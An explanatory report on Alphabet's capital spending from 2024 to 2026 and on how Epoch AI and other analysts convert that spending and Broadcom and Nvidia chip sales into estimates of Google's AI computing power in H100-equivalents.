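# Alphabet's capital spending from 2024 to 2026 and what it shows about Google's compute growth

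## What Alphabet has spent and forecast since 2024

Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $52.5 billion on long-lived assets in 2024 and $91.4 billion in 2025, and it forecasts $195–205 billion for 2026. Most of the money goes to servers, AI chips and the data centers that house them. Google does not publish how many chips it owns, so outsiders estimating how fast its computing power is growing start from this spending, which Alphabet has to report every quarter.

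Capital expenditure, or capex, is money a company spends on things it will use for years, such as buildings and machines. It does not include wages or electricity bills. Alphabet reports capex as a single line in its cash flow statement, "purchases of property and equipment", which covers cash paid during the period, whether or not the machines were in use yet. Guidance is a company's public forecast of a figure such as annual capex. Alphabet's executives usually give theirs on the conference call after each quarter's results. The forecasts are not binding, and executives have revised them often.

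Alphabet calls its servers, data centers and networking equipment "technical infrastructure". Many of the servers run on Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), AI chips that Google designs for its own use and also rents and sells to others. Google also buys AI chips from Nvidia, largely because customers of Google Cloud, which sells computing to other companies, want a choice of chips.

### The record by year and by quarter

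Alphabet's capex rose 74% from 2024 to 2025, based on the 2024 total in PYMNTS's *Pichai* (2025) and the 2025 total in Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026). The midpoint of the current forecast for 2026, $200 billion, would be a further rise of 119%. Even the bottom of the forecast range would be a rise of 113%, so capex would grow faster in 2026 than it did in 2025.

The quarterly figures below come from Alphabet's earnings calls and *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). The last column is free cash flow, the cash a company's operations generate minus its capex.

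| Quarter | Capex | Capex growth on a year earlier | Cash from operations | Free cash flow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q3 2025 | $24.0bn | 83% | $48.4bn | $24.5bn |
| Q4 2025 | $27.9bn | 95% | $52.4bn | $24.6bn |
| Q1 2026 | $35.7bn | 107% | $45.8bn | $10.1bn |
| Q2 2026 | $44.9bn | 100% | $39.1bn | −$5.9bn |
| Q3 2026 | $51.4bn | 114% | $42.3bn | −$9.1bn |

Alphabet's capital spending has grown by about 100% or more year on year throughout 2026. Quarter-on-quarter growth slowed from 28% in the first quarter to 26% in the second and 14% in the third. According to Rijo, capital spending was 40.3% of Alphabet's revenue in the third quarter, up from 23.4% a year earlier.

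### How the forecasts moved

Alphabet began 2025 expecting to spend $75 billion. In July, PYMNTS reported, it raised the figure to $85 billion, and chief executive Sundar Pichai tied the investment to demand from cloud customers. On 29 October, Alphabet raised it again, to $91–93 billion. Chief financial officer Anat Ashkenazi cited cloud demand and growth opportunities elsewhere in the company, and warned that the timing of cash payments could change the reported number. Alphabet spent $91.4 billion in 2025, near the bottom of the last range but 22% above its forecast at the start of the year.

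Alphabet has published three ranges for 2026. The first, on 4 February, was $175–185 billion, with spending expected to rise during the year. Ashkenazi said the computing capacity was for model development at Google DeepMind (the company's AI laboratory), better consumer services and advertising, demand from Cloud customers, and "Other Bets" (Alphabet's younger businesses, such as the robotaxi company Waymo). Ashkenazi also said the reported figure could change with the supply of parts, their prices and, again, the timing of payments. The February range still appears in discussions of Google's computing power, but Alphabet has replaced it twice, so it is no longer the forecast for 2026.

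The April revision was more an accounting matter than a change of plan. In Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), held on 29 April, Ashkenazi raised the range by $5 billion, to $180–190 billion, to include investment related to Intersect, a developer of data center and energy infrastructure that Alphabet had finished buying in March. The added $5 billion does not pay for chips.

Alphabet made the larger revision on 22 July, when it raised its 2026 capex forecast to $195–205 billion. According to the transcript in AllMind AI's *Q2 2026 Alphabet Inc Earnings Call* (2026), Ashkenazi attributed the increase "primarily" to "an acceleration in the delivery of capacity to meet growing demand". This suggests that suppliers and builders were delivering sooner than Alphabet had planned, in which case some of the extra $15 billion could be 2027 spending that arrived early. That seems unlikely to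 be the whole explanation, since Ashkenazi repeated on the same call that capex would rise significantly in 2027. The word "primarily" leaves room for other causes, and more expensive components are an obvious candidate, but Ashkenazi did not put a figure on any of them.

Alphabet kept its forecast range unchanged on 28 October, Gerut (2026) reported in *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*. Capex for the first nine months of 2026 was $132.0 billion, so fourth-quarter capex must be between $63 billion and $73 billion to meet the forecast. Even the low end would require a rise of $11.7 billion from the third quarter, while the largest quarterly rise so far was $9.3 billion, between the first and second quarters of 2026. In percentage terms, the low end is a less unusual rise of 23%, but the midpoint would require 33%, more than in any quarter in the table. Alphabet knew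 its third-quarter figure when it confirmed the range, which is a reason to think spending will fall within it. Given how 2025 ended, a result in the lower half of the range would not be surprising.

Alphabet has given little guidance for 2027. In April, Ashkenazi said that capex would "significantly increase" compared with 2026 and promised a number later. Ashkenazi repeated this in July, but in October said only that more detail would follow in the fourth quarter. Gerut gives an expected $300 billion for 2027 without attributing it to anyone, so it should not be treated as Alphabet's guidance. The figure is not unreasonable, though, since Alphabet would spend $252–292 billion in 2027 if it only maintained the rate its forecast implies for the fourth quarter of 2026.

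Alphabet has also used this wording before. In October 2025 Ashkenazi forecast "a significant increase" for 2026, and the midpoint of the range Alphabet gave in February was 97% above the 2025 total. One example is weak evidence of how Alphabet uses the phrase, but it suggests that "significant" can mean much more than 20 or 30%.

### Servers, buildings and networks

Alphabet does not itemize its capex, but it says that about 60% of its spending on technical infrastructure goes to servers and about 40% to data centers and networking equipment. Ashkenazi gave this split for the third quarter of 2025 and each of the next three quarters. In February 2026 she said that 2025 as a whole had the same split and that 2026 would be "fairly similar".

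The percentages apply to technical infrastructure, not all capex. Alphabet has never given technical infrastructure's exact share of capex, calling it only the "vast majority" or, in April 2026, the "overwhelming majority". If the share were 100%, servers would have cost about $55 billion in 2025 and would cost about $120 billion in 2026 at the midpoint of the forecast. The true figures must be somewhat lower.

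The rounding in Alphabet's reported split makes it harder to estimate how many chips it buys. "Approximately 60%" for servers could mean anything from perhaps 58% to 62%, a difference of $8 billion at $200 billion of capex a year. Quarterly capex nearly doubled between the third quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026 while the reported proportions stayed the same, so spending on servers and spending on data centers must have grown at about the same pace.

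Data center buildings last much longer than servers. Ashkenazi told analysts in February that a building could have an accounting life of 40 years or longer, with shorter lives for some other components. A building that Alphabet pays for in 2026 can therefore hold several generations of servers, so part of the 40% pays for space for chips that Google has not yet bought.

### Paying for it

Until early 2026, the cash that Alphabet's businesses generated covered all of its capital spending, with money left over. That has changed quickly, but its profits don't show the change. Operating income rose 30% to $40.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Capex barely reduces profit in the quarter when Alphabet pays it, because Alphabet charges the cost of an asset against profit over the asset's useful life, as depreciation. In the third quarter, Alphabet paid $51.4 billion in capex and recorded $8.4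 billion of depreciation on property and equipment. The rest of the cost will reduce profits in later years. Depreciation rose from $15.3 billion in 2024 to $21.1 billion in 2025, and Ashkenazi has repeatedly warned that it will keep rising.

Free cash flow, which has no such delay, fell from $24.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to −$5.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and −$9.1 billion in the third. On the July call, Ashkenazi said free cash flow would "remain under pressure".

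Capex was only part of the reason for the third-quarter deficit. Cash from operations also fell 13% from a year earlier, and Rijo traces most of that drop to working capital, meaning money tied up in things like unsold stock and customers' unpaid bills. Working capital absorbed $17.4 billion in the quarter, after releasing $3.8 billion a year earlier. Inventory alone grew from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion at the end of September. Alphabet's results give no reason for the increase, but the company began delivering TPU systems to customers' own data centers in the second quarter, so the increase probably includes hardware awaiting sale.

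If working capital had been neutral, free cash flow in the third quarter would have been positive, at about $8 billion. In the fourth quarter it would still be negative on the same basis, because capex of at least $63 billion would exceed the highest quarterly operating cash flow in the table by more than $10 billion. If fourth-quarter operating cash flow matches that of the last quarter of 2025, Alphabet will generate about $180 billion of operating cash in 2026 and spend $195–205 billion on capex, a shortfall of about $15–25 billion.

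Other large technology companies are on a similar path. In June 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI, compared capex with operating cash flow at five hyperscalers, the largest operators of data centers: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. It fitted a constant growth rate to each measure, using quarterly figures from the companies' regulatory filings from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Capex was growing by about 70% a year and operating cash flow by about 23%. At those rates, the ratio of capex to operating cash flow rises by 38% a year (1.70 divided by 1.23), and the five companies' combined capex overtakes their combined operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

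Epoch AI describes this as a simple extension of trends, not a considered forecast. Starting the cash flow trend at a different date moves the crossing to anywhere between the second and fourth quarters of 2026, and adjusting for seasonal swings delays it by about a quarter. The method also doesn't account for extra cash that the new data centers might earn. For Alphabet alone, Epoch AI projected a crossing in about the first quarter of 2027, but Alphabet crossed in the second quarter of 2026, three quarters earlier.

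The shortfall came from both higher capex, which kept doubling year on year, and lower operating cash flow, which fell in the first half of 2026. Alphabet's ratio of capex to operating cash flow rose from 49% in the third quarter of 2025 to 121% a year later. Single quarters exaggerate the change, but over the twelve months to September 2026 the ratio was still 89%. Free cash flow for that period fell 73% but remained positive, at $19.7 billion.

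Alphabet has covered the shortfall by borrowing and selling shares, and has raised far more than it has needed so far. Its long-term debt rose from $46.5 billion at the end of 2025 to $98.2 billion at the end of June 2026. In June it announced an equity raise of $84.8 billion, including $10 billion from the investment company Berkshire Hathaway, Gerut reports. That money seems not to have arrived all at once. Quartr's *Alphabet (GOOG) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026) reports $49.6 billion from common and preferred stock in the second quarter, and Rijo reports $12.4 billion from new shares and $28.7 billion from new notes (in effect, bonds) in the third. The third-quarter total of $41.1 billion was more than four times that quarter's deficit. Alphabet also bought back no stock that quarter, compared with $11.5 billion a year earlier.

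At the end of June Alphabet held $242.5 billion in cash and marketable securities, including $87.1 billion of shares in other companies. It could have covered the $9 billion shortfall from these holdings, so it probably raised $41 billion in the quarter to prepare for larger bills.

Shareholders have been less comfortable. The stock fell after the July results, and SiliconANGLE's *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again* (2026) linked the drop to the higher forecast. S&P Global (2026) called free cash flow "a notable weak spot" in the same results. On October 28, the shares were down more than 10% in after-hours trading, according to Love and Alba's *Alphabet stock drops after profit and sales fall* (2026). They closed the next day 12.64% lower, EconoTimes reported in *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026).

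The October fall is harder to attribute to capex, because Alphabet had not changed its forecast. Google Search revenue had grown 12%, below the 15% analysts expected, and David Wagner of Aptus Capital Advisors told clients that investors feared AI was taking business away from search. Luke Lango, an independent analyst whom Gerut also quotes, blamed the fall on Alphabet "funding the AI buildout with shareholders' money instead of its own cash". Both explanations are plausible, and we can't tell from the share price which is right. After the 12.64% fall, Alphabet must issue about 14% more shares to raise the same sum.

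Alphabet's capex will very likely keep rising, given the $1.08 trillion of commitments listed in its third-quarter filing, some of them stretching past 2031, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*. But the 2026 growth rate of 119% is probably close to a peak. Operating cash flow rose 13% over the first nine months of 2026. That may understate the health of the business, since cash from operations before changes in working capital rose about 34% in the third quarter. If operating cash flow reaches about $180 billion in 2026, as looks likely, growth at those two rates would bring it to roughly $205–240 billion in 2027. Capex of $300 billion would then leave $60–95 billion to find elsewhere, which is about the size of the June equity raise and looks manageable for a company with Alphabet's reserves. Another year of 119% growth would mean capex of almost $440 billion and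 a gap of around $200 billion or more. Investors might supply that much once, but it is difficult to see them doing so every year.

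## How analysts turn the spending into an estimate of computing power

Analysts estimate Google's computing power either from Alphabet's capital spending, assuming a rate of hardware improvement, or from suppliers' sales, which they use to estimate the number of chips. Epoch AI has published both kinds of estimate.

Both approaches depend on distinguishing a company's installed base, which is all the computing power it holds at a given date, from its annual additions, which are what it acquires in one year. Capex pays for additions, so doubling capex doesn't necessarily double the installed base.

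### H100-equivalents

Google's chips differ so much in speed that counting them one by one means little. The seventh-generation TPU (v7), which went into production in the second half of 2025, performs almost twelve times as many operations per second as the v5e, a low-cost chip from 2023. Epoch AI therefore converts every chip into H100-equivalents (H100e), after Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024:

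H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit speed ÷ the H100's peak 8-bit speed)

A v7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so one million v7 chips equal about 2.3 million H100e, while one million v5e chips equal 0.2 million.

"8-bit" means that the chip uses eight binary digits to represent each number. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that it uses 8-bit because developers now widely run models with it and the major laboratories also train with it. The choice seldom changes the comparison between chips, because halving the number of bits usually doubles any chip's peak speed.

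The speeds come from specification sheets, but real performance also depends on memory, software and the connections between chips. According to Epoch AI, the conversion is most accurate for training models, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck, and less reliable for running them. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's 8-bit computing power grew by a factor of 2.6 in one year, while its capacity to run AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6. A forecast in H100e can therefore be accurate about the hardware but understate the growth in the work it can do.

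### Starting from the dollars

The simpler method multiplies two growth rates:

growth in annual additions ≈ growth in capex × growth in price-performance

Price-performance is the computing power that one dollar of AI hardware buys. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) assumes that it improves by about 30% a year, the historical average for AI chips. At that rate, with hyperscaler capex growing by about 70% a year, the computing power that the spending buys would grow by a factor of about 2.2 a year (1.7 × 1.3).

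Epoch AI stated the result more loosely, as two- to threefold growth in computing capacity. It put the calculation in a footnote and called a more detailed forecast out of scope. It also relied on what happened in 2025, when hyperscaler capex grew 70% and the world's AI computing power roughly tripled.

The rule assumes that the share of capex going to AI chips stays about the same, that price-performance improves at roughly its usual rate, and that chips arrive in about the year the company pays for them. Alphabet's unchanged 60/40 split between servers and everything else somewhat supports the first assumption, although not every server holds AI chips. The rule also gives only a growth rate. To estimate how much computing power Google will have, an analyst needs a starting figure, which has to come from counting chips.

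### Counting the chips

Google designs the TPU's overall architecture but buys the finished chips from Broadcom, which handles the physical design and orders production from the manufacturer TSMC. Broadcom reports its AI revenue every quarter. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales describes how to estimate the number of TPUs from that revenue.

The first step is to estimate how much of Broadcom's AI chip revenue comes from Google. That revenue was $12.2 billion in Broadcom's 2024 fiscal year. Its executives have said that custom processors make up 65–70% of such revenue and networking products the rest, which implies $8–8.5 billion for custom processors. Meta, the other main customer, reported spending about $1 billion with Broadcom, leaving $7–7.5 billion for Google. Applying the same method to the 2025 figure of $20 billion gives about $13 billion for custom processors, with Google's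 share perhaps 90%, or roughly $12 billion. Analysts' own estimates range from $11 billion to $13 billion.

Epoch AI also checked the 2025 figure by scaling up the 2024 figure in line with Alphabet's capital spending, which gave $12–13 billion. The chip count therefore depends partly on the spending figures, so agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

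Analysts next estimate what Google pays for each chip. Epoch AI adds up the cost of the processor, its memory, its packaging and parts such as the circuit board, then adds Broadcom's profit. It puts Broadcom's gross margin at about 60%, with a plausible range of 50–65%. At 60%, a chip that costs $5,000 to make sells for $5,000 ÷ (1 − 0.6), or $12,500. The same chip would sell for $10,000 at a 50% margin and about $14,300 at 65%.

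The table gives Epoch AI's price estimates for recent TPUs. The last column divides the median price by the chip's speed in H100e.

| TPU | Median price to Google | Range | H100e per chip | Price per H100e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| v5e | $2,700 | $2,000–3,500 | 0.20 | $13,600 |
| v5p | $6,000 | $5,000–7,600 | 0.46 | $12,900 |
| v6e | $4,100 | $3,400–5,000 | 0.93 | $4,400 |
| v7 | $12,000 | $9,800–14,700 | 2.33 | $5,100 |

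Finally, Epoch AI has to estimate which chips Google was buying in each quarter. This is the weakest step, because Google publishes little about its production mix. Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with experts and on the dates when Google announced each chip, and it assumes that production switches quickly from one generation to the next.

In January 2026, Epoch AI revised its assumptions after feedback from experts. According to its *Changelog*, the new estimate had only about 5% more TPUs than the old one but 36% more computing power, mainly because it moved Google onto newer chips sooner. An analyst who knew Google's TPU spending exactly could still misjudge its computing power by about a third.

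To account for uncertainty, Epoch AI runs the calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges. It reports the median and a range that contains 90% of the results. For the third quarter of 2025, Epoch AI's *AI chip production* gives a median of 729,000 v6e chips, with a range of 563,000 to 921,000. For the v7, which was only starting production then, the median is 51,000 and the range is 24,000 to 78,000. Most of Epoch AI's ranges run from about two-thirds of the median to about 1.5 times the median.

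Analysts estimate Google's Nvidia chips differently because Nvidia sells to many companies and doesn't publish how much each one buys. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership starts with Nvidia's statements that its largest customers account for about half of its data center revenue, then uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among them. Google's share comes to about 8% in 2024 and 9% in 2025. Epoch AI considers it unlikely that the 2025 share was as low as 5% or as high as 15%. It then raises the chip count by 3–6% because the largest buyers probably pay less per chip.

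The underlying Nvidia totals are more certain than the TPU ones. Chief executive Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation (which includes the H100) and the equivalent of 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation by October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million for Hopper and 2.5 million for Blackwell. Google has not disclosed comparable figures that could be used to test the TPU model.

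Counting both kinds of chip, Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025. That was a quarter of all the AI computing power sold worldwide since 2022, and more than any other company held. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that TPUs made up about three quarters of Google's total, whereas the other hyperscalers relied mainly on Nvidia. The 5 million includes chips that Google rents to cloud customers and chips it had received but not yet switched on. If installation takes three months, Epoch AI estimates that the installed total was about 4 million.

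For an older estimate, covering mid-2024, Epoch AI converted chips at 16-bit precision and took its TPU numbers from other research firms, so comparing that estimate with the 5 million would not give a meaningful growth rate.

For 2026, the evidence on TPUs is more recent than the evidence on ownership. Epoch AI estimated in November that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, with combined computing power of 2 million H100 equivalents (H100e). That was twice the computing power shipped in the second quarter, from about 65% more chips. Broadcom had begun shipping an eighth-generation TPU, the 8i, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*.

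Google no longer receives all of these chips. Epoch AI could credit every TPU to Google until the end of 2025, but the AI company Anthropic has since ordered $21 billion worth from Broadcom. Epoch AI expects Anthropic to own 10–20% of the TPUs made in 2026.

### A worked example for 2026

Combining the two methods gives a rough projection of Google's computing power at the end of 2026. The calculation below uses Epoch AI's figures and Alphabet's guidance, but it is not an Epoch AI forecast.

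If Alphabet spends $200 billion in 2026, the midpoint of its guidance, and price-performance improves by 30%, Google will add 2.8 times as much computing power in 2026 as it did in 2025 (200 ÷ 91.4 × 1.3).

The next input is how much computing power Google added in 2025. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates total 2.2 million H100e of TPUs between January and 2 November, or about 2.7 million for the full year if shipments continued at October's pace. Google's 9% share of Nvidia's output, extended to December in the same way, adds about 0.8 million. The total is 3.5 million H100e, slightly more than the 3.3 million Google would have added if its installed base had tripled, as the world's did.

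| Added in 2025 (million H100e) | Price-performance in 2026 | Added in 2026 | Installed base at end of 2026 | Growth during 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.5, from the chip estimates | Up 30% | 10.0 | 15.0 | 3.0× |
| 3.5, from the chip estimates | Flat | 7.7 | 12.7 | 2.5× |
| 3.3, if the base tripled | Up 30% | 9.5 | 14.5 | 2.9× |
| 3.3, if the base tripled | Flat | 7.3 | 12.3 | 2.5× |

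Price-performance changes the estimate by 2.3 million H100e, much more than the choice between the two 2025 figures or the width of Alphabet's guidance, which both make little difference. Moving from $195 billion to $205 billion raises the first row only from 14.7 million to 15.2 million H100e.

The growth rates are also more reliable than the totals. Google's growth in 2026 depends on what fraction of its installed base it added in 2025 (3.5 of 5 million, or 70%) and on how fast additions grow. In the first row, additions grow by a factor of 2.8, so the installed base grows by a factor of 1 + 0.7 × 2.8, or about 3. If Epoch AI has overestimated Google's chips by the same proportion in every year, the 5 million and the 15 million are both too high, but the threefold growth still holds. Errors that affect one year more than another, such as a wrong date for the switch to a new TPU, would distort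 the growth rate.

### How the rule did in 2025

The rule performs poorly on 2025. Capex rose 70% and price-performance rose 30%, so the computing power added worldwide should have been 2.2 times the amount added in 2024. Epoch AI estimated 2.7 times from its chip count.

The estimate based on spending is further off for Google alone. Alphabet's capex rose 74% from 2024 to 2025, which implies that Google added 2.3 times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024. Epoch AI's tables imply that it added 3.5 times as much, with about 1.0 million H100 equivalents (H100e) added in 2024 and 3.5 million in 2025.

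Epoch AI estimates that TPUs and purchases from Nvidia together made up about a third of Alphabet's capex in both years, so its figures don't support the explanation that Google devoted a larger share of its budget to AI chips. Estimated spending on TPUs rose by about 61%, from $7.9 billion to $12.8 billion, which is less than the rise in capex. Purchases from Nvidia roughly doubled, from about $9 billion to $18 billion.

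Most of the gap seems to come from price-performance. Google spent most of 2024 buying v5e and v5p chips at around $13,000 per H100e, and most of 2025 buying the v6e at $4,400. On average, Google got 2.3 times as much computing power per dollar spent on TPUs in 2025 as in 2024. Nvidia's customers got about 40% more computing power per dollar when Nvidia moved from Hopper to Blackwell, which also exceeded the 30% assumption, though by much less.

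Price-performance jumps when a company switches to a much better chip and may hardly improve in between. A rate of 30% a year can therefore be right as an average over several years but badly wrong when applied to a single year, as it is here. Some of the apparent jump may also be an error in the model, because it depends on Epoch AI's date for the switch to the v6e. If Google began buying that chip in quantity earlier in 2024, it added more computing power that year, and its growth in 2025 was smaller, than the model estimates.

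By the same reasoning, the 30% assumption looks too generous for 2026. The v7 costs slightly more per H100e than the v6e, so switching to it doesn't lower Google's cost of computing power, though Google may benefit in other ways because the v7 has more memory and is better suited to training. The 8i could lower that cost, but Broadcom started shipping it only partway through the year.

Broadcom's shipments so far suggest the same. It shipped roughly 3 million H100e of TPUs in the second and third quarters of 2026, between 2.1 and 2.5 times the amount a year earlier. The range depends on whether one compares calendar quarters or Broadcom's fiscal quarters, which end about two months sooner. Alphabet's capex in the same two calendar quarters was about 2.1 times its level a year earlier. Excluding Anthropic's share, Google's TPU additions have probably grown no faster than its spending.

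The comparison leaves out Nvidia chips and the last months of the year, when shipments should be larger. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* reports that Broadcom's AI chip revenue was $16.7 billion in its third fiscal quarter and is forecast to reach $21.7 billion in its fourth. But Alphabet's capex also has to rise steeply in the fourth quarter to meet its guidance, so strong shipments then would not by themselves show that price-performance had improved. For now, about 12.7 million H100e looks like a better guess for the end of 2026 than 15 million.

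### The worldwide trend

Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5 times a year. In January 2026 it had estimated growth of 3.3 times a year, but that trend started in 2022 and so included 2023, when Nvidia's H100 first sold in volume and the computing power added grew about sixfold.

Growth of 2.5 times a year is faster than the 2.2 times that the spending rule gives for the industry, so the rule has somewhat underestimated growth since 2024, not only in 2025. With capex growing 70% a year, price-performance would have to improve by about 47% a year to produce 2.5-fold growth, unless AI chips also took a growing share of capex.

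Epoch AI found some evidence that the pace has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown was not statistically significant and might reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of July.

If Google's additions grew 2.5 times in 2026, matching the worldwide rate, it would add about 8.8 million H100e and end the year with 13.8 million. Alphabet's capex is growing considerably faster than 70%, which would normally put Google ahead of the worldwide rate. But Google had an unusually good 2025, when the v6e cut its cost per H100e by about two thirds, and it has not had a similar improvement since.

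## Where spending and computing power diverge

The estimate of 12.7 million H100e for the end of 2026 assumes that a dollar of Alphabet's capex buys as much computing power as it did in 2025. Several things can make that assumption wrong, but many of them change only the level of the estimate and not its growth rate. If 40% of every year's spending goes to buildings and networks, for example, spending on servers still grows as fast as the total. An error distorts the growth rate only if its size in percentage terms changes from year to year.

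### Spending that buys no chips

Alphabet's 60/40 split between servers and everything else has barely moved, but rounding could hide a small change. If servers fell from 62% of technical infrastructure spending in 2025 to 58% in 2026, Alphabet could still say "approximately 60%" in both years, but server spending would grow by a factor of 2.05 instead of 2.19.

The share of capex that goes to AI chips could matter more. Alphabet doesn't publish this share, but Epoch AI estimates that it was about a third in both 2024 and 2025, so roughly a quarter of capex buys other server hardware, such as ordinary processors and storage. If the AI chip share rose from 33% to 40% in one year, Google's spending on AI chips would grow about 20% even if its total capex stayed flat.

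Offices are a small part of Alphabet's capital spending. Its *Form 10-Q* (2026), the second-quarter report to US regulators, shows that the value of its office space in use grew by $2.3 billion in the first half of 2026, when capex was $80.6 billion.

Energy projects are a new part of Alphabet's capex. Alphabet bought Intersect for $5.9 billion, but the cash flow statement lists acquisitions separately from capex, so the $5 billion that Alphabet added to its April forecast is probably for building Intersect's projects, not for buying the company. This $5 billion is 2.5% of the capex expected for 2026, so leaving it out would lower that year's growth factor only from 2.19 to 2.13.

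Google needs buildings and power supplies before it can run its chips. In a year of heavy construction, capex therefore overstates the computing power Google gains that year. Capex in later years can understate the gain, because Google is filling buildings it has already paid for with servers.

### Component prices

When memory or another component becomes more expensive, Alphabet pays more for the same machine. If server prices rose by 10%, the roughly $120 billion that Alphabet may spend on servers in 2026 would buy what $109 billion bought before.

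For TPUs, the effect of higher memory prices depends on how much Broadcom raises its own price. Suppose a chip costs Broadcom $5,000 to make, including $1,500 for memory, and sells to Google for $12,500. If memory prices double and Broadcom passes on only the extra cost, Google pays $14,000, or 12% more. If Broadcom keeps its 60% margin, Google pays $16,250, or 30% more.

Alphabet has never said how much component prices have added to its capital spending. But Pichai told analysts on the February call that shortages of power, land and supplies were his main worry, and shortages tend to raise prices.

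Judging by Broadcom's shipments, the computing power of the TPUs Google buys has grown about as fast as Alphabet's capex in 2026. If components did become much more expensive, better chips seem to have offset the higher prices, but price-performance seems to have improved far less than the usual 30% a year.

### Google's chips and Nvidia's

Google gets far more peak computing power per dollar from its own chips than from Nvidia's. Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 imply a cost of about $4,700 per H100e for TPUs and about $22,500 for Nvidia hardware.

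These figures overstate the gap. Epoch AI derives Google's purchases from Nvidia's data center revenue, which includes networking equipment and complete systems, whereas the TPU price covers little more than the chip and its circuit board. Google also records its TPU designers' pay as research expense, so capex excludes part of the cost of a TPU.

Even so, a modest change in the mix of chips can have a large effect on how much computing power Google adds. If Google had moved $5 billion from Nvidia chips to TPUs in 2025, at those average prices, it would have added about 4.3 million H100e instead of 3.5 million, a gain of 24% with no change in capex. A shift toward Nvidia would have reduced the total. Google doesn't fully control the mix, which depends partly on what its cloud customers ask for.

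H100e figures also leave out improvements that don't raise a chip's peak speed. Alphabet said in April that its TPU 8i runs models with 80% better performance per dollar than the previous generation. The company's claim is about running models, so it doesn't mean Google will get 80% more H100e per dollar.

Software can matter as much as hardware. Alphabet cut the unit cost of running its Gemini models by 78% during 2025, which it attributed to model optimization, efficiency and better utilization. If the unit is a fixed amount of work, the same money bought about 4.5 times as much work at the end of the year as at the start. Capex and H100e counts don't measure this gain.

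### The wait between paying and running

Deployment lag is the time between paying for or receiving a chip and running it in a data center. When Pichai was asked in February how Google would close the gap between demand and capacity in 2026, he said it was "a function of what we have done in the prior years".

Alphabet's balance sheet listed $78.6 billion of property and equipment not yet in service at the end of 2025 and $122.8 billion six months later. These figures include half-built data centers and servers awaiting installation, and Alphabet doesn't report the two separately.

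Spending rose just as fast as this total. On both dates, the total equaled about nine months of capex at the average rate of the preceding half-year. That figure is only a rough guide to the average wait, and the wait for chips is probably much shorter, since buildings take longer to complete. But the ratio gives no sign that the wait was lengthening in the first half of 2026.

A constant lag has little effect on growth. The table below shows the projection with flat price-performance under different lags, with each year's new chips spread across the quarters in proportion to capex.

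| Deployment lag | Running at end of 2025 (million H100e) | Running at end of 2026 (million H100e) | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.0 | 12.7 | 2.5× |
| Three months | 3.9 | 10.1 | 2.6× |
| Six months | 3.0 | 8.1 | 2.7× |

A constant six-month lag would reduce the computing power in use at the end of 2026 by more than a third, but growth would be slightly faster than with no lag. A lengthening lag would slow growth. If late buildings or power connections stretched the lag from three months to six during 2026, the computing power in use would grow by a factor of 2.1, from 3.9 million to 8.1 million H100e.

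#### Depreciation as a check

Alphabet starts depreciating an asset when it goes into service, so depreciation gives some indication of how much equipment is running. Depreciation rose 38% in 2025, while capex rose 74%. In the third quarter of 2026, depreciation rose 49%, Rijo reports, while capex rose 114%.

Depreciation depends on all the equipment in use, including machines bought years ago, so its slower growth doesn't show that less than half of the new equipment was running. Suppose a company owns $150 billion of equipment, retires none of it, and buys $50 billion more in one year and $100 billion in the next. Its purchases double, but its total equipment grows by only 50%, from $200 billion to $300 billion. Depreciation would also grow by roughly 50%, even if every machine started running on the day it arrived.

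The balance sheet supports the depreciation figures. The original cost of technical infrastructure in service rose from $203.7 billion to $247.2 billion in the first half of 2026, an annualized growth rate of about 47%.

Computing power is almost certainly growing faster than depreciation, because newer chips provide much more of it per dollar. Alphabet's 2025 capex was about a quarter of the original cost of all the property and equipment it held at the end of that year, while the chips Google added in 2025 made up about 70% of its AI computing power. Depreciation is therefore useful mainly for spotting delays. Its growth rate has been increasing (it was 43% in the first half of 2026), as one would expect if the new machines were going into service.

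#### Equipment that arrives before the bill

Capex can also understate how much Alphabet acquired in a period because of when it pays its bills. At the end of June 2026, Alphabet owed $29.1 billion for property and equipment already on its books, up from $10.6 billion a year earlier. Capex for those twelve months was $132.4 billion. Adding the $18.5 billion increase in unpaid bills brings the assets acquired to about $151 billion, 14% more than capex.

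Alphabet will report those bills as capex when it pays them. Some of the steep rise needed in the fourth quarter of 2026 could therefore be payment for machines that arrived months earlier, so capex could jump without a similar jump in new computing power.

### Computing power that Google rents

Rent does not count as capex, even when Google has full use of the machines. Until recently this made little difference. In February, Ashkenazi said Alphabet mostly built its own data centers and leased "on occasion". In July, she said that Google would temporarily use more third-party capacity, starting in the third quarter, while it built its own, and that the cost would put modest pressure on profit margins.

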